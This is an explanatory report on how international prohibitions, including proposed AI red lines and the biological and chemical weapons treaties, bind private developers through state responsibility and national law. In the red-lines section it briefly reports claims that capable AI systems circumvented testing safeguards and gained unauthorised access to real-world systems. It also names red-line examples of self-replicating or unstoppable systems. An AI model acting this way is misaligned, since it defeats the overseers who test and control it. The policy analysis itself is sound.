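# How international prohibitions can bind private AI developers

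## Why a ban agreed between states does not reach a private developer

In an international prohibition, states promise never to make, hold or use something. Such treaties have covered biological weapons since 1975 and chemical weapons since 1997. Scientists, campaigners and some governments now want similar agreements for artificial intelligence (AI). They usually call for red lines, which are specific AI behaviours or uses that states agree to prohibit for everyone. But governments build few of the most capable AI systems. Companies train the rest, and open-source communities and individuals modify and republish some of what the companies release. These private developers do not sign treaties, and a treaty between states normally does not bind them.

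Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty binds its parties, which must perform it in good faith. Those parties are states or, sometimes, international organisations. A treaty applies to a company only through the law of the country where the company operates. In the United Kingdom, a treaty normally does not change anyone's domestic rights or duties until Parliament passes a statute. Courts in the Netherlands can apply some treaty provisions directly, but in practice a prosecutor there still needs a statute that defines the offence and sets the penalty. The laws, agencies and penalties that a state uses to apply a treaty to people and companies are called its national implementation. A state that fails to implement a treaty cannot use its constitution or a stalled bill as an excuse, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars states from citing domestic law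 to justify not performing a treaty.

Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* summarizes whom international law binds on AI. States have obligations under treaties, general principles of law, and custom, which is practice that states follow because they accept it as law. Individuals must not commit international crimes. Corporations, the most important actors in AI, have the weakest obligation, a social responsibility to respect human rights that is only an expectation and that no international court can enforce against them.

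### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is the most prominent campaign for an AI ban between states. Two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign, which they launched on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. In the call, more than 300 public figures and more than 90 organisations urge governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with workable rules and robust enforcement. The campaign endorses no particular list of red lines, but its examples include AI control of nuclear launches, systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that cannot be shut down immediately if people lose control of them.

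Most of the red lines given as examples would restrict private developers. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes red lines on uses from red lines on behaviours. A ban on a use, such as mass surveillance, restricts whoever deploys or operates the system. A ban on a behaviour, such as helping a user to make a biological weapon, restricts the system's design. The explainer proposes that developers prove before deployment that a system will not cross such a red line, but adds that developers of many current large language models probably could not prove this.

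The campaign's plan relies on states for enforcement, so it would bind companies only where governments implement it nationally. A treaty would harmonise the rules, and governments would write them into domestic law, license advanced systems, order safety audits and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would verify compliance.

In early December 2026, with less than four weeks to the deadline, no such agreement exists. The campaign's lower target for the end of the year was a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a ministerial statement by willing states to launch them. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed a milder statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories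 want mandatory testing before deployment and want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, but the statement does not ban anything. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India among the powers that had not signed. That same week, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

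On 9 November six states and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits signatories to comply with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so the companies' obligations still depend on domestic law. The declaration sets no shared risk limits. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, and that CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

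Diplomats have also failed to open treaty negotiations on another of the campaign's examples, weapons that kill without meaningful human control. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). Two days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Even that framework, which need not prohibit anything, could come almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

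### When private conduct counts as the state's own

A state that joins a ban promises not to do the banned thing. Whether a laboratory's work breaks that promise depends on attribution, the rules for when a person's or company's conduct counts as a state's. The standard statement of these rules is the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. States never turned the articles into a treaty, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, relies on them as reflecting customary international law in many respects. In July 2025 it repeated that only an act or omission attributable to a state can make that state responsible.

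Private conduct is by default not attributable. Four of the exceptions could matter for an AI company:

- Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries and armed forces. A government research institute may qualify. A company does not become an organ merely because the state owns its shares.
- Article 5 covers bodies to which the law delegates governmental authority, such as a private firm that guards prisoners, while they exercise that authority. A company with legal power to certify other companies' models would act for the state when it certifies, and for itself when it trains a model of its own.
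- Article 8 covers people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that a state afterwards acknowledges and adopts as its own. Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 without orders that anyone could prove. Once Iran's leaders had endorsed the seizure and decided to prolong it, the ICJ held in 1980, the occupation became an act of the Iranian state.

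Most of the argument has been about control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped choose their targets. The Court held that this involvement did not make the contras' abuses of civilians American acts, which would have required the United States to have effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

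The Court considered the question again in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the massacre of more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica, and distinguished two tests. Under the first, a group with no official status still counts as an organ of the state if it depends on the state completely and is in effect its instrument. Otherwise, the second test applies, and the state is responsible only for operations that it instructed the group to carry out or had effective control over. A claimant must prove this for each operation. The Bosnian Serb army met neither test, although Belgrade had given it money and supplies. The Court also declined to use the looser standard of "overall control", which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had adopted in 1999.

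The tests for attributing a private company's conduct to a state are hard to meet. A government that subsidises an AI company, buys its products and helps it find electricity does much less than the United States did for the contras, which was not enough for attribution. A laboratory that builds a particular system on a ministry's instructions will meet the tests, but very few others will.

### The duty to prevent harm by others

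Serbia still lost part of its case. The Court held that Serbia had done nothing to restrain the Bosnian Serb leaders, despite having real influence over them. Serbia was responsible for this omission even without the killings being attributed to it. The reasoning belongs to a wider body of law on due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by private actors it can control. A state that takes those steps meets its duty even if the harm still occurs.

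The idea dates to the ICJ's first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949). In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying and held it responsible because its authorities had warned no one. The Court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. In that form, the duty depends on knowledge, so a government could avoid it by choosing not to investigate.

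Environmental law has since closed much of the gap. In the *Pulp Mills* case between Argentina and Uruguay (2010), the International Court of Justice required states to use all the means at their disposal to avoid significant damage to a neighbour's environment. It treated a failure to assess the likely effects of a risky project as a failure of diligence. The Court gave the fullest account of this duty in its advisory opinion on climate change, delivered on 23 July 2025 at the General Assembly's request. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and courts treat them as weighty evidence of what the law is.

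The Court said that a diligent state needs legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and must be vigilant enough to make them work. The state's rules must govern both private and public operators within its jurisdiction or control, with effective monitoring. The law firm Clifford Chance concluded in *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) that a state may breach its obligations by regulating private actors inadequately.

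The standard a state must meet rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm and with the state of scientific knowledge. A state with ample resources and developed institutions must do more than a poor one. Non-binding norms and recommended technical practices can help to fix the standard, which is relevant to AI because many international commitments on it are voluntary. Scientific uncertainty is no defence for a state that disregards plausible indications of risk. A state becomes responsible if it failed to take all the measures within its power, not simply because the harm happens. This holds for every state, including those that never joined a climate treaty.

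### Whether states already have a duty to regulate catastrophic AI risk

If customary international law binds states that refuse to sign a treaty, it can perhaps partly substitute for an AI treaty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that it does. They cite the precautionary principle, under which states should not postpone preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty if delay may have irreversible consequences. They say this is a general principle of international law that has spread from the environment to any existential risk to humanity. They also cite the right to life in human rights law, which obliges states to take active steps against threats to life. In their view, the two together require states to regulate AI development now. Their evidence of the risk is expert opinion, including a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers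 thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war.

Several steps in the argument are open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the contours of the precautionary principle. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as a guide, "where applicable", to the standard of conduct under an existing duty to protect the environment, not as a free-standing duty covering every technology. The Court could also rely on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the best available science, whereas Druzin and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on how likely an AI catastrophe is. But the leaders who signed the September 2026 call wrote that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, so their governments would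 find it hard to deny plausible indications of risk. Human rights duties raise a separate difficulty, because states owe them chiefly to people within their jurisdiction and the victims of an AI disaster could be anywhere.

The larger weakness of the argument is that a state may satisfy a duty to regulate through licences, audits, liability rules or other measures, without prohibiting anything. The argument is fairly persuasive against a government that ignores the risk altogether, but it does not establish a red line.

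### A laboratory in a state that joined the ban

Suppose that states agree by treaty never to develop AI systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation. Country A ratifies the treaty, and a private laboratory there then trains such a system. (A state that has signed but not yet ratified only has to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.) Whether Country A is in breach depends on the facts and on the kind of promise it made.

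| What happens in Country A | Treaty only bans development by states (attribution) | Treaty obliges states to prevent development (due diligence) | Treaty obliges states to outlaw development within a year (duty to legislate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year passes with no law; no laboratory has tried | No breach | Probably no breach yet | Breach |
| No law after the year; a laboratory trains the system openly | No breach | Breach | Breach |
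| A law exists but no agency enforces it; a laboratory trains the system | No breach | Breach | Breach only if the duty includes enforcement |
| A law exists, with competent inspectors; the laboratory deceives them | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| A law exists; a ministry instructs the laboratory to train the system | Breach | Breach | No breach if the law is adequate |

If a ban covers only what states themselves do, a private laboratory in Country A can build the forbidden system openly and with the government's knowledge without putting Country A in breach, because the laboratory's conduct is not attributed to the state. A research grant to the laboratory would not change this. Country A would be in breach if it instructed the laboratory to build the system, or if it later took over the model and declared the laboratory's work its own.

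It is unsettled whether a state can be held responsible for a failure of due diligence before harm occurs. In the Bosnia judgment the Court held that a state answers for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. In the climate opinion it said the duty to prevent applies where there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has yet occurred. Drafters could avoid the problem by naming the training run as the event to prevent. Without such a clause, Country A would have only its customary duty, which concerns significant harm to others, and a model that never leaves the laboratory's servers may harm nobody.

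A state can breach the duty to legislate earlier than its other duties. If Country A has not passed the required law by the deadline, it is in breach the next day, even if no laboratory is yet capable of breaking the rule. Other states can check whether it has passed the law by reading its statute book, although they learn little about enforcement this way.

In every row, only Country A can be in breach of the treaty. If it is, it must end the violation and make reparation to the injured states, which must prove that the breach caused their loss. The laboratory has no obligations under the treaty, and its directors face a fine or prison only if some country's law provides for it.

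### Four routes from international law to private conduct

Of the four routes, only direct liability under international criminal law reaches a private person without a domestic statute. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted two businessmen, Bruno Tesch and his deputy, whose firm had supplied Zyklon B to Auschwitz. Both were hanged. Today the International Criminal Court, a permanent court, can try individuals, but not companies, for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. An engineer who built an AI system to help someone commit one of these crimes could face trial there, but training a forbidden model is not itself a crime under the Court's statute. Making it one would require an amendment, which would bind only the members that accepted it, and neither the United States nor China is a member.

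When an international ban requires states to legislate, each state defines the crime, investigates it and tries those accused. The biological and chemical weapons treaties work this way. So does Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to pass laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction to non-State actors, meaning people and entities not acting under any state's lawful authority. A private developer then answers to a national court under a national statute, so the ban reaches developers only through the countries that pass and apply one.

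A duty to prevent requires a government to enforce good laws, not just pass them. It can also cover dangers that no legislature foresaw. But the duty is vague, so neither the government nor the company can be sure in advance how much effort is enough, and a court may not decide until years after the harm.

If a state is responsible for private acts as such, its efforts to prevent them do not matter. The state answers for the company's conduct as if it were its own, and no one has to prove that it instructed or controlled the company. Space law treats private space activity this way. Under such a rule, Country A would be in breach in every row of the table in which a laboratory trains the system, including the one where the laboratory deceived competent inspectors. That risk would give a government good reason to license and supervise its laboratories closely, but might also lead it to decline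 to ratify.

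## The Biological Weapons Convention: a duty to legislate with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and has 189 parties, according to NTI, a Washington non-profit. In Article I they promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons. Article IV obliges each party to stop anyone else in its country from doing so. The UN's disarmament office calls Article IV "a complete innovation" in a guide for governments (UNODA, 2023), because earlier arms limitation treaties offered no direct precedent for requiring domestic laws.

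Article I of the convention bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, rather than listing forbidden germs. A vaccine laboratory may therefore hold an anthrax culture that would be unlawful in a weapons workshop. This purpose test suits dual-use materials, which have both peaceful and prohibited uses, and it covers organisms that nobody had made in 1972. But under a criminal law that copies the test, prosecutors must prove both that someone held a dangerous culture and that its purpose was not peaceful.

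### What Article IV asks of a state

Article IV requires states to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" biological weapons work. A state can prohibit the work by making it a crime, but to prevent it, the state also needs to know who handles dangerous organisms and keep those organisms from people who should not have them.

Japan already had a law against biological weapons when the Aum Shinrikyo sect released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. *National Implementation Measures* (Pearson and Sims, 1998) cites later reports that the sect had also been working on anthrax and botulinum toxin. In 1992 it had sent a team to Zaire, supposedly to treat Ebola patients but allegedly to bring back the virus.

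Whether such a failure breaches Article IV depends on the kind of duty the article imposes. The University of Bradford's *Background Brief 4* notes that the European Union has suggested it amounts to an "obligation of result". If the required result is that nobody develops such weapons, Japan was in breach no matter how hard its police had tried. If Article IV requires only due diligence, whether Japan was in breach depends on what the police should have noticed. No party took Japan to the Security Council over the sect, and the convention has no court of its own to settle the point.

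The words "any necessary measures" are just as open, since they could mean whatever it takes to stop the work or whatever each government thinks it needs. The article does not use the word "legislation", and Pearson and Sims report that some states examined their existing laws and decided they needed nothing more. UNODA confirms that the parties have never agreed on a checklist. Richard Guthrie, who reports from the convention's meetings, calls Article IV a "positive obligation to self-enforce a negative obligation" in CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025).

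Article IV requires each party to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", so a party may choose a statute, a decree or an amendment to its penal code. A stalled bill does not excuse a party from this duty. But Article IV sets no deadline, unlike the duty to legislate in the example of Country A, so other parties cannot say exactly when a legislature's delay became a breach.

The duty extends to a party's territory and to anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. It covers a foreign company's laboratory on the party's soil and a military base the party runs overseas. Guthrie stresses that the parties are states, not governments, so the convention's rules apply to all activity in a country, including work the government neither owns nor runs. The text does not clearly cover a party's citizen who makes a weapon in another country.

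### What review conferences read into it

The parties meet about every five years to review the convention, and much of the detail now associated with Article IV comes from the declarations they adopt by consensus. These declarations help interpret the treaty without amending it, and their verbs are mostly "invite", "note" or "call upon".

In 1980 the parties invited states that had passed laws to send the texts to the UN. By 1991 nobody could establish how many had done so because the UN had mislaid the file in New York, according to Pearson and Sims. Two researchers preparing for that year's conference found that very few parties had adopted measures, and reprinted five national laws. The conference created an annual form on which each state answers twelve yes-or-no questions about its laws, regulations and other measures. At the United States' suggestion, the conference also invited parties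 to apply their rules to citizens abroad where their constitutions allow.

At the 1986 conference, the parties noted the importance of securing laboratories against theft and of teaching scientists and doctors about the ban. In 1996, after the Tokyo attack, they recognised a need to exclude terrorist and criminal use. The conferences of 2006, 2011 and 2016 explicitly called for penal legislation and asked states to cover companies as well as citizens acting abroad. But the 2011 conference only noted the value of voluntary management standards for everyday laboratory practice, according to Arms Control Law's *Increasing assurance under the BTWC through biorisk management standards* (2020).

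### A British law before ratification and an American one fifteen years after

The United Kingdom passed its Biological Weapons Act in February 1974, a year before it ratified the convention. The act repeats the treaty's purpose test almost word for word and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It applies to companies, and directors who consent to a company's offence are also guilty. Parliament later extended it to acts committed abroad by British nationals and by companies incorporated in the United Kingdom, so a British firm cannot escape the law by moving the work to a foreign laboratory.

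The United States ratified the convention in March 1975 without a comparable statute. Work on one had begun in 1973, but Congress did not pass one until the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which President George H. W. Bush signed in May 1990. For the fifteen years after ratification, the country had no federal law written to stop private citizens from making biological weapons.

The American act also allows a life sentence, and it applies abroad when the offender or the victim is American. The original version required prosecutors to prove that the accused held the agent "for use as a weapon".

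### The plague order of 1995

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory worker in Ohio with links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier in Maryland. He wrote on the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist and gave his employer's registration number as his own. The supplier sent the vials. Harris then telephoned to ask why they were taking so long, which made the staff suspicious enough to alert the authorities. Investigators found the vials, unopened, in the glove compartment of his car.

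Owning plague bacteria was not a federal crime. Harris said he was researching defences against an Iraqi germ attack, and prosecutors would have struggled to prove that he wanted a weapon. They charged him with fraud for the lies in his order, and he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and received probation. If he had told the truth about himself and the supplier had still sent the vials, prosecutors would probably have had nothing to charge him with.

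Congress responded in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required the health department to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. The department published its final rule that October. Laboratories that sent or received a listed agent had to register, and the sender had to confirm that the recipient was registered. This made the supplier responsible for checking people like Harris. A list is also easier to enforce than a purpose test, because a prosecutor only has to prove what was in the vial, but it does not cover organisms that officials have not yet added.

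The rule covered only transfers, so a laboratory that already held anthrax and never shipped it could stay unregistered. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, Congress made it a crime to possess an agent without a reasonable peaceful justification and required anyone holding a listed agent to register. A private person's possession of plague bacteria thus became a federal offence in itself more than 25 years after the United States accepted Article IV.

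### What counts of national laws can show

VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments draft laws to implement the convention, had surveyed 141 states by November 2012. Its *MSP 2012 Statement* (2012) reports that only 34 of them, or 24%, had a criminal penalty for developing biological weapons. The share was 11% in Africa, 18% in Asia, 19% in Latin America and the Caribbean, 60% in Eastern Europe, and 78% in the group of Western states. VERTIC had surveyed only nine states in the Western group, so the worldwide share was probably somewhat higher than 24%.

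National implementation has since improved. de Vries (2023), in *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention*, finds a clear increase in penal laws over 18 years, coinciding with the adoption of Security Council Resolution 1540. Feakes (2022), then head of the convention's small support unit, reported that states still had half of the biological weapons measures that the resolution's monitors look for, a lower share than for nuclear or chemical weapons. In August 2023, the UN's disarmament research institute and VERTIC launched a public database of national measures (UNIDIR 2023).

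Biosecurity laws, which govern who may hold dangerous organisms and what research they may do, are patchier. The 2021 Global Health Security Index found that 94% of the 195 countries it covered had no national oversight of dual-use research.

A count of the laws on the statute book can miss that a law that looks complete may still fail in court. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge against a man accused of possessing ricin, a plant toxin, because a drafting error had left ricin outside the American offence. Congress later corrected the text, but a survey taken before the correction would have counted the United States as having a working law. VERTIC's *Background documents* list articles on both the error and its correction.

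The counts also don't show whether anyone looks for offenders. Guthrie notes that companies have supplied illicit weapons programmes without their own governments knowing, and that some states lack the money to enforce the laws they have. The number of prosecutions would be a poor measure too, since a country that brings none may have no offenders or may simply have nobody investigating. Much of the information comes from governments themselves. Pearson and Sims went through the 41 annual returns circulated in May 1996 and found that hardly any gave even the title of a law.

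### Why the convention has no inspectors

The 1972 convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to run a vast secret biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. In 1994 the parties to the convention set up the Ad Hoc Group to consider verification and draft a legally binding instrument, known as the protocol.

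By the spring of 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. An international organisation would have made occasional visits to declared sites, many of them private, and could have investigated suspected violations.

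The drafts would also have made Article IV more precise. A 1997 version would have required each party to pass penal laws, apply them to its citizens abroad and set up a National Authority, a government office that deals with the treaty body. The negotiators took most of this from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the text was still in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

The American pharmaceutical industry opposed routine visits. An inspector who sampled a fermenter or read a production record might obtain a valuable strain or process, and companies feared that a visit alone could start rumours of weapons work. They also doubted that visits would catch violators, because a plant that makes vaccines can also make a weapon and its operators can clean the equipment within hours. The industry's trade association preferred investigations that a state could start only with evidence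 of a violation. The chemical industry, by contrast, had helped design the inspections of its own plants.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol's text and said that redrafting could not fix it. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* gives national security and commercial interests as the stated reasons. American officials also argued that the protocol would not detect cheating.

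Industry's objections were only part of the reason the protocol failed. The American government had its own biodefence secrets to protect, including projects that *The New York Times* revealed that September. Other governments disagreed about export controls, which several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen. The text had also lost supporters who wanted stricter checks, because each concession to companies and defence ministries made the visits less likely to find anything.

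At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the parties suspended the meeting for a year. When they returned in 2002, they agreed to hold annual discussions, with no verification. Since 2006 the convention has had a support unit that organises meetings and helps states that ask, but it has no power to inspect. The annual budget is just over $2.1 million, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022).

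A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. In 2022 Russia became the first to file a complaint, alleging that the United States was running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation, and the United States, Britain and France voted against. Each permanent member has a veto, so the Council is unlikely to act on even a well-founded complaint against one of them. The convention provides no penalty for a state that merely neglects to pass or enforce a law.

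### The working group's unfinished text

In 2022 the parties reopened the subject by creating a working group on strengthening the convention. Its mandate covers national implementation and verification, and allows it to propose legally binding measures (UNIDIR, 2026). The *Draft final report of the Working Group* (BWC Working Group, 2025) notes that the decision to create the group left the Ad Hoc Group's mandate unchanged, so the old negotiations could in theory resume as well.

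When the Working Group's ninth session ended in August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of a draft report, some of it only informally. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that this agreement is provisional, so no state is committed to any part of the report if the whole report fails. The group decides by consensus. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

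The draft would create one body to review scientific developments and another to promote cooperation and assistance. Its only step on verification would be to set up another group to continue the discussion. The section on national implementation was the shortest when Guthrie described it in August 2025, and it mostly encouraged states to do more, for instance by adopting codes of conduct and naming a contact point.

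As of early December 2026, the group has adopted nothing that would bind a state or a laboratory. Its last session is scheduled for 7–11 December, and any report will go to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

### Reaching individuals through the companies that sell DNA

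In 2002 American scientists announced that they had built live poliovirus from mail-order DNA. In 2006 a journalist at *The Guardian* had a short fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. People who cannot obtain a dangerous organism may now try to make it, and many would have to buy the DNA. Companies that make DNA to order are therefore in much the same position as the supplier that Harris deceived.

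When a customer uploads a genetic sequence to a DNA synthesis company, the company's software compares it with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Staff review any worrying match and check that the customer belongs to a real institution and has a plausible reason for the order. They can then ship the DNA, ask questions or refuse, and may report a suspicious customer to the police. In 2009 several large manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol.

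Most of this screening began as voluntary practice. American guidance in 2010 and British guidance in 2024 recommended it but did not require it. Also in 2024, the White House issued a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy from sellers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, and two months later his AI Action Plan again called for screening as a condition of federal research funding. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty for sellers in the EU. Such a proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

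Some narrower rules are legally binding. The United States regulates DNA that can produce certain listed viruses the same way it regulates the viruses themselves, so both seller and buyer must register. Many countries also require an export licence for genetic material from listed pathogens. These rules give a company good reason to look for listed agents, but they do not require it to investigate its customers or look for anything else.

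A funding condition does not bind companies or hobbyists who pay with private money, though Article IV is meant to cover them, and they can buy from a seller that does not screen. Laboratories can also buy desktop machines that make DNA on site, where no supplier reviews each order unless the manufacturer has built in a check. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 companies legally shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

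Software that searches for known sequences may also overlook new ones. Microsoft researchers reported in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the screening programs failed to recognise them. After the developers updated the programs, they still missed about 3% of the redesigned toxins judged most likely to work. When the working group met in August 2026, its chairman cited recent reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature. Article I already bans such viruses if their purpose is hostile, but a seller whose database contains only known pathogens may not recognise an order for one.

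## The Chemical Weapons Convention: criminal law and inspection of private plants

Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway, was a legal organisation. The Tokyo government had registered it as a religious corporation in 1989, which gave it tax breaks and some protection from official scrutiny. The sect built a chemical weapons plant near Mount Fuji, and its front companies bought the ingredients from ordinary suppliers. Its first fatal sarin attack, in Matsumoto in June 1994, eventually killed eight people. The subway attack the following March killed at least 13 and injured thousands.

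Police had evidence before the second attack. Neighbours of the compound complained of foul smells in July 1994, and later that year police chemists found a breakdown product of sarin in the soil. But no Japanese law specifically banned making or keeping sarin. Prosecutors could have charged the sect's chemists with preparing to commit murder, but they would have had to prove a plan to kill, and the maximum sentence was two years. Japan restricted exports of sarin's ingredients as a member of the Australia Group, in which states coordinate export controls, but Aum bought its supplies inside the country. Police used the kidnapping of a notary's office worker as the legal ground for a raid planned for 22 March 1995. Aum's leaders expected the raid and attacked the subway two days before it.

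Japan enacted two laws within weeks. Officials had already drafted one of them so that Japan could ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it did that September. This law bans chemical weapons and requires companies to get permits for the most dangerous chemicals and to report on others. Under the second law, making or possessing sarin or a similar poison carries up to seven years in prison, and releasing it carries up to life. In December parliament gave officials limited powers to question religious corporations and see their accounts. None of these laws could apply to what Aum had already done, so prosecutors relied mainly on charges of murder and attempted murder. Japan hanged 13 members of the sect in 2018.

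### What Article VII asks of a state

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. Unlike the biological treaty, it has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. It also specifies more exactly which laws governments must pass.

Under Article VII, each party must prohibit people and companies anywhere on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids states to do. The article explicitly requires criminal penalties, so a policy statement or an industry code of conduct is not enough. A party must also not permit these activities in places it controls outside its territory, such as land its army occupies.

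A party must also apply its criminal law to its nationals abroad. In 1993 Aum bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia, where Australian police later found signs that it had tested sarin on the animals. If Australia and Japan had both been parties with complete laws, Australia could have prosecuted the Japanese chemists for what they did on its territory, and Japan could have prosecuted them as its nationals. The duty covers only individuals, so a party can comply without applying its law to what its companies do overseas. Britain went further in its Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which applies worldwide to British companies as well as nationals and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. In the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 132 of the 193 parties report laws that fully cover nationals abroad, and nine more report partial coverage.

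Each party must also set up a National Authority, and Somalia is the only party that has not. The Convention does not specify which ministry should house the office or how many staff it needs. The OPCW notes that some National Authorities do not hear when another ministry changes a relevant law.

### A ban that covers chemicals on no list

Like the biological treaty, the Convention defines a weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has only the types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

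Chlorine, for instance, purifies drinking water and is on none of the Convention's lists. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped cylinders of it on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Also in 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent. That type of agent was not on the lists then either, but the attackers' purpose was enough to make it a chemical weapon.

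In February 2026, five European governments announced that epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog, had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denies killing him. The OPCW's then Director-General replied in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity is use of a chemical weapon, whether the chemical comes from an animal or a laboratory.

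A national law that bans only listed chemicals would miss all three cases. According to the OPCW, 139 parties had reported laws with the full definition of permitted purposes by July 2025. Lists also go out of date. In 2019, the parties agreed to add Novichok agents to the Convention's strictest list, and the change took effect for all of them in June 2020. Five years later, only 82 parties were known to have updated their domestic rules or to have rules that update automatically.

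### One private plant under Article VI

The purpose test determines what is illegal, but inspectors cannot visit every building that contains a toxic chemical. Article VI therefore requires each state to ensure that people on its territory use such chemicals only for permitted purposes, and an annex specifies which plants the state must declare. Three lists, called schedules, rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much peaceful industry needs them. A fourth category covers large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because their equipment could often make other chemicals.

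| Category | Example | State must declare a plant that makes more than (per year) | OPCW may routinely inspect a plant that makes more than (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, ricin | 100 g for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | 100 g, the same as for declaration |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne (less for three especially toxic chemicals) | 10 tonnes (less for the same three) |
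| Schedule 3 | Phosphorus trichloride | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes (30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine) | 200 tonnes |

Thiodiglycol is used in ballpoint-pen ink and textile dyes, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas. A British company that makes 40 tonnes of it a year must tell Britain's National Authority how much it made last year and how much it expects to make next year. The Authority, which is part of the energy department, collects figures from about 350 organisations through a secure website, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The government then sends its declaration to the OPCW. The forecast is due at least 60 days before the year begins, and the record of actual production is due within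 90 days of the year's end.

The state is responsible for the declaration. If the figures are wrong, the OPCW raises this with the British government, and only the British government can raise it with the company. The state therefore needs a domestic law that compels the company to answer truthfully.

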